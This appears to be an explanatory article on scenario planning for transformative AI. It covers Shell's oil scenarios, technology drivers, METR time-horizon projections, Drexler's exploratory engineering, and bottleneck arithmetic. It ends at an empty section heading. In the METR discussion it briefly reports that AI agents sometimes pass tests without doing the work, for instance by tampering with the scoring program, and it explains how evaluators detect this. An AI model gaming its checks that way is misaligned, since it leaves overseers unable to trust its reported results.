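# Scenario planning for transformative AI: building coherent scenarios from technology drivers

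## Scenarios, forecasts and transformative AI

Scenario planners prepare for an uncertain future by describing several possible futures, each in enough detail to judge how a plan would fare in it, and then keeping or changing the plan. Military strategists used the method first, the oil company Shell took it up in the early 1970s, and in the last few years researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed a decade of computer-science papers that used scenarios to look ahead at new technologies. Of the 59 papers they found, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and 20 of those came out in 2022 or later.

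Transformative AI is AI that changes society as broadly and lastingly as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is hard to plan for because so much would change together. A planner who changes only one detail of today's world would therefore test very little.

### The basic terms

A *scenario* describes one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one, and the path to it from the present. In one simple scenario, by 2030 AI agents write most commercial software, firms stop hiring junior programmers, and universities close a third of their computing courses. A *forecast* states what will happen, or when, with a probability attached, such as a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system can finish a week-long software project without help. Anyone can check that forecast when 2028 ends. The scenario has no probability attached, and its author has not failed if the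 universities keep their courses open. Scenario writers aim for plausibility rather than prediction, as Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger explain in *Anticipating Impacts* (2023).

The path in an AI scenario usually starts from *technology drivers*, which are measurable inputs or trends that advance AI capabilities. One driver is the computing power developers use to train their largest models. It has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute.

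A *predetermined element* is a future development that present causes have already determined, so every scenario must include it. For example, developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many capable models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. A scenario for 2030 may include strict licensing of new models or no licensing at all, but today's open models will be in circulation in both cases.

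A *critical uncertainty* is a factor that greatly affects the outcome and could turn out in more than one way. Sarma and colleagues single out whether current methods will reach general human-level ability with more computing power and data, or whether researchers will need new approaches. Experts disagree, so a set of scenarios needs at least one future for each answer.

A scenario is *coherent* if all its parts could be true together and each follows from causes in the scenario. Suppose that in one scenario, AI systems do most office work in 2032 and income-tax revenue keeps growing at its old rate. The writer has to explain where the taxed wages come from (perhaps new kinds of jobs, or much higher pay for the remaining workers) or change one of the two claims. Otherwise, a finance ministry that bases its budget on the scenario is preparing for a future that nothing in the scenario would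 bring about.

### Kahn, Wack and the rain on the Ganges

Scenario planning grew out of planning for nuclear war, where experience helped little because nobody had fought the kind of war the planners expected. Herman Kahn joined RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947 and made his career in military strategy and war games, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. The business school IMD credits him with bringing scenario planning to the US military in the 1950s, but *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) dates its development at RAND to the 1960s. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) wrote *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* partly to clear up a long confusion over what the word "scenario" means, and they sorted the techniques into three schools.

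Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it on corporate planning. Since 1965, Shell's planners had used a system that covered six years, the first in detail, and in practice they assumed that existing trends would continue. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes the first experiment, in which his team combined two uncertainties about the French market, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise its oil rules, to get four scenarios. The result disappointed everyone because combining obvious uncertainties gave managers four obvious, conflicting strategies and no reason to choose among them. But while studying how the uncertainties affected one another, the planners noticed that some of what they had called uncertain was already settled.

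Wack illustrates predetermined elements with the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the river's upper basin, something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. Planners can foresee this because the rain has already fallen and only its consequences are still to come. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* repeats Shell's shorter version, "It has rained in the mountains, so it will flood in the plains." Wack adds that there are seldom enough predetermined elements to determine a single path into the future, and that errors in studies of the future come more often from poor observation than from poor reasoning.

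In 1971 and 1972, Shell's planners saw that oil import needs in America, Europe and Japan were climbing faster each year and that only the Middle East could supply the increase. They then asked whether each producing country would want to supply it. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink within about five years, which gave it a reason to prefer higher prices to higher volumes. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but it would then earn money that it could not usefully spend and that would lose value to inflation, unlike oil left in the ground. The planners found no country with both ample reserves and ample need for the revenue. They concluded that a sharp rise in the price was predetermined, but that its date, its size and the reactions to it were uncertain. Their scenarios of September 1972 put the rise in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

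Shell's planners also wrote a business-as-usual scenario, so that managers who had never doubted that future could see what they would have to believe for it to happen. It required three separate miracles. Prospectors had to find enough oil in every province at once, although Shell's staff gave each province about a 30 per cent chance. Producers had to be willing to run down their reserves for money they did not need. And there could be no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand, because the world would have no spare capacity to meet one.

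This is the field's founding success story, but it is a single case, reported by Wack, who ran the project. Even he reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 presentations, and he concluded that a scenario has no effect until it changes how a manager sees the world.

### Three kinds of scenario

Lena Börjeson and her colleagues, in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), sort scenarios into three kinds according to the question the user wants answered. Most later writers have kept these kinds.

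| Kind | Question | A planning question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | If present orders for chips go through, how much power will data centres draw from the grid in 2029? |
| Exploratory | What could happen? | Would a school examination system still work if every pupil had an expert AI tutor, and if only some had? |
| Normative | How could a goal be reached? | What has to happen, and in what order, for outside inspectors to examine every leading AI model by 2030? |

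FoAM's *scenario methods* lists two forms of each kind of scenario. Predictive scenarios are either forecasts or "what if" studies, which predict the result of a specified event. Exploratory scenarios are either external, which explore forces the planner does not control, or strategic, which explore the possible consequences of the planner's own choices. Normative scenarios are preserving if adjusting the present system can achieve the goal, and transforming if the system itself prevents it.

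People disagree about whether the first kind counts as a scenario. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that early scenario writers such as Kahn would not have called a prediction a scenario, but they include predictions because so many practitioners use the word that way. The dispute matters in practice because readers often take a vivid account of 2030 as a prediction, whatever its author intended. Authors should therefore say when they are exploring possibilities, and give a probability when they are making a prediction.

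AI policy relies mostly on exploratory scenarios. Kieslich and colleagues recommend them when officials must assess a technology's effects before they occur, because these scenarios start from the present and let officials test a policy against several outcomes. Normative scenarios become useful once someone has chosen a goal. The planner starts at the goal and works backwards, asking at each step what must already be in place.

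### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy first defined it in 2016 by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Sarma and colleagues note that modellers often quantify it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of mental work. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, defines it as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society".

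*Human-level AI* is defined by what a system can do. One common definition is machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person; a stricter one is machines that outperform people at every task. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means something close to this, though writers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. *Superintelligence* surpasses people in most or all domains.

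Either sort of threshold can come first. Convergence Analysis gives examples of transformation without human-level AI: a narrow system that makes energy so cheap that scarcity ends, or a totalitarian state that uses AI to beat its rivals and then never loses power. Conversely, a company could build a human-level system but keep it in-house for legal or strategic reasons, and daily life outside the company would change little for a while.

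A test can't directly show whether AI meets a definition based on its effects. Writers therefore use a proxy, usually the share of human tasks that AI can do, but they choose very different shares. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whose work Convergence Analysis cites, suggests near-complete automation. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect that rapid social change might begin with a general system that outperforms half of skilled adults. Definitions also differ on when a system qualifies. The research group Epoch AI counts a system as transformative if it *would* bring such a change once widely deployed, so it qualifies as soon as it exists. Convergence Analysis prefers to define transformative AI as AI that *causes* the change, so it would seem to qualify only when the change arrives. Two forecasters using these different definitions could agree on every event and still give dates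 years apart.

### Why a date is not a plan

Experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, so a date alone is probably not enough for planning. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. In the same survey, the median answer for "full automation of labor" was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how the questions were worded. Sarma and colleagues treat the gap as evidence that wording strongly affects the answers.

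More recent figures do not settle the matter, and experts also disagree about narrower questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famously hard problem in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 he moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Early in 2026 the estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus was about 2033, using a less demanding definition of AGI than most.

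Differences in definition can hardly explain all of the 17 years between Kokotajlo's date and the 2047 of the 2023 survey, because the AI Futures Project's model also uses a very demanding definition: AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The comparison is rough, since the survey covered every task and its respondents answered about two years earlier. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude, more generally, that people with similar training often interpret the same data very differently.

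Most of these dates are also for when a capability will first exist, which few planners are asking about. Sarma and colleagues separate three events: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its deployment in widely used products and workflows; and the point where it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. They find that most forecasting methods address the first, and fewer address the second or third. An education ministry mostly needs forecasts of the third. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. That lag is a weak guide to AI, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and a capable enough AI might speed its own deployment. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs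 before 2045 could both be right.

This source warrants some caution. Its human authors state that language models drafted most of the text, which they then checked and revised. They do not call it a systematic review, so the finding about what the methods forecast is their judgement of the main approaches (surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend lines), not the result of a count. The finding does hold for nearly all the forecasts just quoted.

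Better forecasting would narrow the spread, but Wack thought it would not solve the deeper problem, which is that forecasts fail at turning points, when planners most need them. Forecasts are often right, he argued, because the world often stays the same. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for American economic growth in 1982 was 2.1 per cent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent.

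Officials cannot choose a policy from a probability alone, even a perfect one. An official who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still does not know whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance, and two people who accept the same number can sensibly act differently if one has more to lose. When an attack is plausible and would be terrible, defence planners have long prepared for it without first settling how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way, using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of choosing one date and optimising for it.

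### The order of work

Scenario planning still uses forecasts as inputs. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, and specific arrival dates as weak ones. This is a good reason to start with the drivers and derive the dates at the end.

A national court service might use scenarios to decide in 2026 how many judges and courtrooms it will need in 2032. Its planners first project a range for each driver, such as investment and computing power. From these they estimate in which years AI systems might gain capabilities such as drafting a claim, researching case law, or arguing a small dispute from start to finish. Then they trace the consequences. If a claim costs almost nothing to draft, more people will sue, and defendants' lawyers and the court's own clerks will use the same systems. For questions that remain open, such as whether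 the law will let an AI system represent a client and whether technical progress will slow, the planners combine the possible answers and discard combinations that contradict themselves. They write a narrative with dates and actors for each remaining combination. They then check each narrative for conditions that have persisted from 2026 without a reason, such as a judge still hearing the same number of cases a year, and assess how likely the whole story is. Finally, they test the plan for new judges and courtrooms against each scenario to see where it fails.

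## Projecting capabilities from technology drivers

A planner who starts from the drivers has to measure both the inputs to AI development and what AI systems can do, because no known formula converts an amount of computing power into, say, the ability to argue a small legal claim. Forecasters therefore extend the trend in measured capability and use the drivers to judge how long that trend can hold.

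### The drivers and their limits

*Training compute* is the computing work used to build a model, and *inference compute* is the work used to run it once it is built. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much performance developers get from a given amount of compute, and it rises as their methods improve. The other main drivers are investment, chips and electric power. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group updated on 5 November 2026.

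| Driver | Latest growth rate | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× a year since 2020 | Training runs may reach their longest useful length around 2027 |
| Inference compute | No separate rate; sales of AI chips, which do both kinds of work, give a rough guide | World chip production |
| Algorithmic efficiency | No rate given | Unknown |
| Investment | Cost of training a leading model: 3.5× a year | Capital spending on AI is already near $1 trillion a year |
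| Chips | Computing capacity sold each quarter: 2.5× a year; performance per dollar: 1.49× a year | Price gains come in jumps, with each new generation |
| Electric power | No rate given; the largest sites are approaching one gigawatt | A gigawatt site takes about two years to build |

The figures for training are consistent with one another. If spending on a training run grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys about 50% more computing each year, training compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year, and the measured rate is fivefold.

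Part of this growth comes from training for longer. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Leading models should reach that length around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stop getting longer, yearly growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 divided by 1.4), unless developers compensate, for example by training on more chips at once.

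More chips at once may be hard to get, because training compute has grown twice as fast as chip sales. The leading companies have kept up this growth partly by taking a larger share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that they can keep doing so for perhaps a few more years. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production, which already takes nearly $1 trillion a year and would have to speed up. Epoch AI's dashboard gives a more optimistic outlook, describing the trends as set to continue through 2030.

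Computing capacity up to the end of 2028 is close to a predetermined element, while capacity in 2031 depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must already have started, or be about to start, almost every such site that will run before the end of 2028. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028.

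Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest driver to measure from outside. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. Perplexity then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI concedes that it used little test data, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. But if thezvi's reading is right, one source of progress can stall for years while another takes over, so planners should be wary of tying a projection to a single driver.

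AI systems that help with AI research may also be speeding up the drivers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent speed-up at the company to such systems, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative.

### Measuring capability in hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, produces the capability measure that forecasters extend most often, the time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an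 AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which in simple form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 0.8.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. Success rates near the horizon also vary from task to task. When METR gave GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer therefore needs to know which tasks fall into each group.

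METR (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Many people now use a figure within this range. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, gives nearly the same answer. The frontier score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The two measures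 draw on overlapping models and similar kinds of test, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either reflects useful work.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Suppose a planner wants to know when AI will complete, half the time, a software task that takes a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The number of doublings needed is

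log₂(167 / 12) = log₂(13.9) ≈ 3.8

With a doubling time of 89 days, 3.8 doublings take 338 days and end in January 2027. With a doubling time of four months, they take a little over 15 months and end in May 2027. With a doubling time of seven months, they take almost 27 months and end in April 2028.

METR later tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, and in May 2026 reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. The model's 80 per cent horizon was about 3.1 hours. The table repeats the calculation for both horizons, and its last row starts from a figure for OpenAI's own research work.

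| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% (February 2026) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| At least 16 hours at 50% (May 2026) | 3.4 | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% (May 2026) | 5.8 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 16 minutes at 80% on real research tasks (October 2026) | 9.3 | January 2029 | November 2029 | March 2032 |

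The choice of success rate matters about as much as the choice of trend. At a four-month doubling, requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 moves the date from mid-2027 to April 2028. Naam reads the 80 per cent horizon of Mythos Preview as 4 hours, which would bring that date forward to February 2028. Many users would need more than 80 per cent. For example, a court that let an AI system handle small claims could hardly accept failure in one case out of five.

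The planner must also choose a doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) A company can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget many times over in a year, but once that budget is a large part of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If so, the 89-day trend reflects a temporary catch-up, and a planner should give more weight to the columns for four and seven months. Faster progress in algorithms would favor a shorter doubling time.

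### Where the projection breaks

The 167-hour target is ten times longer than anything METR's early-2026 tests could measure well, and METR marks every estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models had few tasks left to fail. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people around 16 hours, and the 95 per cent interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, they would reach month-long tasks in October 2027 starting from the low end of that interval, or in November 2026 starting from the high end.

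The human times are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and estimated the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, carries this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move a projected date by about five months if horizons double every four months. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

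Changing the tasks can also alter the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same.

Doublings may not be equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, whereas outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, which may explain some of the fast growth since 2024. It can't explain all of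 it, because the best horizon also rose from 60 to 320 minutes between February and November 2025, doubling roughly every 3.7 months while already above this range.

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs, and human reviewers then decide which to re-score. These decisions can greatly affect results on the longest tasks. If a group contains five tasks, deciding that an agent cheated on one lowers its success rate in that group by up to 20 percentage points. Reviewers can also penalize legitimate runs. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which agents lost marks for aiming at a stated score threshold, although they had followed their instructions correctly.

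The largest gap is between test tasks and ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can check, and METR compares agents with people who are new to the project. Most jobs involve colleagues, unwritten knowledge and goals that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, so a court service cannot use a chart about software to predict when agents will be able to do legal work.

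OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports results from the company's own researchers' work. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam uses a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. He calculates that agents meet it only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Naam acknowledges that a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR uses for comparison, which explains part of the gap but leaves a factor of three or four.

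Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. A rough calculation suggests how this fits with OpenAI's rising success rates. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50 per cent horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are little evidence for a curve, and the 80 per cent values lie far below the task lengths in the data. Still, it is plausible that agents now finish many long tasks they used to fail, but still fail some short ones. For work that needs reliability, even the last row of the table may be too early.

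### What is easier to predict than the date

The direction of change is fairly safe to project because METR's estimates rise in every version of its data. Re-analyses change the starting level more than the rate.

Planners can also make some predictions about which capabilities will improve fastest. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's newer tests, which add longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, models are still improving exponentially in some areas but remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

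The exact order in which capabilities will arrive is much harder to foresee. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Few people would have guessed these gaps between technical tasks at the same company from descriptions of the work.

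Another fairly safe assumption is that a given capability will keep getting cheaper. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, a fixed amount of computing will cost about one-eleventh as much in 2032 as in 2026, even without better methods. The court service can therefore expect anything AI can draft today to be very cheap to draft by the end of its planning period. This assumption doesn't extend to the newest models, because the cost of training one has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

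It is nearly impossible to predict which company will lead. On METR's original scores, the company with the longest time horizon changed four times during 2025, from Anthropic to OpenAI, xAI, OpenAI again, and back to Anthropic. Many of the differences were smaller than the measurement error. A projection of the overall trend made in January 2025 would have been reasonably accurate, but a scenario that depended on one company staying ahead would have failed by the spring.

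Even people who follow AI closely get dates wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a forecast that the best 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. About a month later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which left ten months for the single doubling needed to reach 24. Another group used data up to April 2026 to forecast the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. They expected it to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts a model released in September 2026 at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although it had nearly saturated their tests. Both forecasts were too slow, while Naam's figures suggest that forecasts about real work have been too fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*,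 thezvi observes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

### Drexler's alternative: what is possible, without a date

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early books on nanotechnology, projects capabilities without predicting when they will arrive. In his method, which he calls *exploratory engineering*, the engineer asks what known science would allow people to build once they had the tools, relies only on well-understood principles, and leaves wide safety margins for whatever remains unknown. The engineer can then conclude that something at least as capable as the design is possible. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach orbit, but his equations did not show when one would. The first satellite flew in 1957.

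Drexler (2018) makes an argument of similar form about AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London. AI systems come out of research and development, which he describes as "a bunch of tasks to automate", most of them narrow and technical. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do these too, and each one it takes over makes the next improvement come sooner. The whole technology then advances faster and faster, with people still directing it and without any single machine having to rewrite itself. Drexler recalls a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing the settings for a training run would require human judgement. A DeepMind paper then showed software doing it better than people.

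The argument depends on whether research breaks down into tasks of this kind. OpenAI's success rates suggest that much of it does, but deciding what is worth testing may be an exception. In METR's November tests, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. However, they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. The lack of useful designs doesn't contradict Drexler, who expects people to keep supplying insights for some time, though fewer as the work proceeds. His claim is hard to test because it has no date.

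His critics cite his record as a reason to doubt his picture of AI. In 1995 he and six other futurists made predictions for the next 30 years, and a later comparison ranked his predictions last. He expected three things by 2026 that have not happened: complete molecular assemblers (machines that build objects atom by atom), doctors reviving people frozen after death, and human minds copied into computers.

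Drexler's defenders reply that he reasons well about what is possible and has almost entirely stopped predicting when it will arrive. They add that in 1986 he predicted a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, when hardly anyone else imagined one, and that if his other predictions came true by the 2050s, his timing would have been off by only a factor of two. Critics answer that his picture of the future was persuasive but wrong, and not only about timing.

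The reply answers the charge of bad timing, since an argument about possibility cannot provide a date and the 1995 predictions went beyond what the method supports. It is weaker against the wider charge, because nobody has built a molecular assembler and his claim that one is possible remains untested after decades. His claim about AI research is easier to test. Companies already automate some of the tasks and publish success rates for them, and anyone can check whether the list of automated tasks is growing. A set of scenarios that runs into the 2030s should therefore include at least one with automated AI research, even if the planners distrust every date in the table above. They can vary the year it arrives between scenarios.

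## Working out what the capabilities change

Suppose the projections suggest that by 2029 AI systems will draft a small legal claim as well as a solicitor does. This is of little use to a court service planning for 2029 until its planners work out who will use the systems and how everyone else will respond. They can trace this *chain of consequences* with five questions: what becomes cheap, who adopts it, what that changes for others, how the others respond, and what feeds back into AI development.

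In this scenario, AI makes legal claims cheap to draft. If a solicitor charges £600 to draft one, hardly anyone sues over an unpaid bill of £300, but if drafting costs £5, many people might. The heaviest early users would probably be firms with thousands of small debts to collect, because one system can handle them all. Some defendants who would once have ignored a claim, and lost automatically, will instead have an AI system write a defence for almost nothing, and the court will then have to hold a hearing.

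Some invented figures show how much the responses matter. If the court receives 100,000 claims a year and defendants contest 10 per cent of them, it holds 10,000 hearings. If claims triple and defendants contest 30 per cent, it holds 90,000. A planner who considered only the first adopters would have expected 30,000. The court may then raise its fees or use AI to settle simple cases, which changes the number of claims again. The firms' subscriptions also help AI developers pay for chips, and the record of which arguments won can become training data.

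Drexler's *Rethinking Our Options* sketches a chain of this kind for robots. Better robots attract more buyers, higher sales lower their cost, and more robots at work produce more training data, which makes the next robots better. As robots spread through supply chains, they also lower the cost of making other things, including more robots. Drexler gives no figures, so the chain indicates the direction of change but not its speed.

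Chains like these are easy to extend but hard to check, so it helps to mark each link as *well supported* (there are cases or measurements), *disputed* (informed people disagree and the evidence does not settle it) or *guessed* (there is only an argument). In the court example, the tripling of claims is a guess, and everything after it depends on that guess.

### Bottleneck arithmetic

AI usually speeds up part of a job. If it makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

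1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80 per cent of a ten-hour job ten times faster, those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes. The other two hours stay the same, so the whole job takes 2 hours 48 minutes, which is 3.6 times faster. Even if the eight hours shrank to nothing, the job would still take two hours, so it can never run more than five times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instant |
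|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Once AI does a large share of the work quickly, speeding it up further gains little, but having it do more of the work can gain a lot. A planner should therefore ask what work people still do and whether anything could remove the need for them to do it.

The formula assumes that people put all the time they save into the remaining work. If a programmer writes code ten times faster but the colleague who reviews it has no more time than before, unreviewed code piles up.

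### Code written and software released

The best evidence on this comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with internal Microsoft data to see when each developer first used each of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

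Developers who had adopted all three kinds wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved bundles of changes), worked on 50 per cent more projects, and published only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions for others to use). The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data do not show which explanation is correct.

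Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort such as review. If the stage below produces *A* times as much and human effort stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the stage below supplies 1 per cent more, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code can make up for scarce human effort. Their results fit a σ of 0.25, which means that extra code can hardly make up for it at all. At that value, and with θ set at 0.8 for illustration, unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 71 per cent, whereas output would have no ceiling if σ were 1 or above.

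This study was not a randomised trial, and developers may take up an agent just as they start a busy project. The researchers matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The commit figure is still less certain than its precision suggests, because a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), which Demirer and colleagues cite, found that AI tools made experienced developers 19 per cent slower. The gap between code and releases is harder to explain by differences between developers, since both numbers come from the same people. But the study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and many web services update without publishing a release.

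### Drexler's case for going around the obstacle

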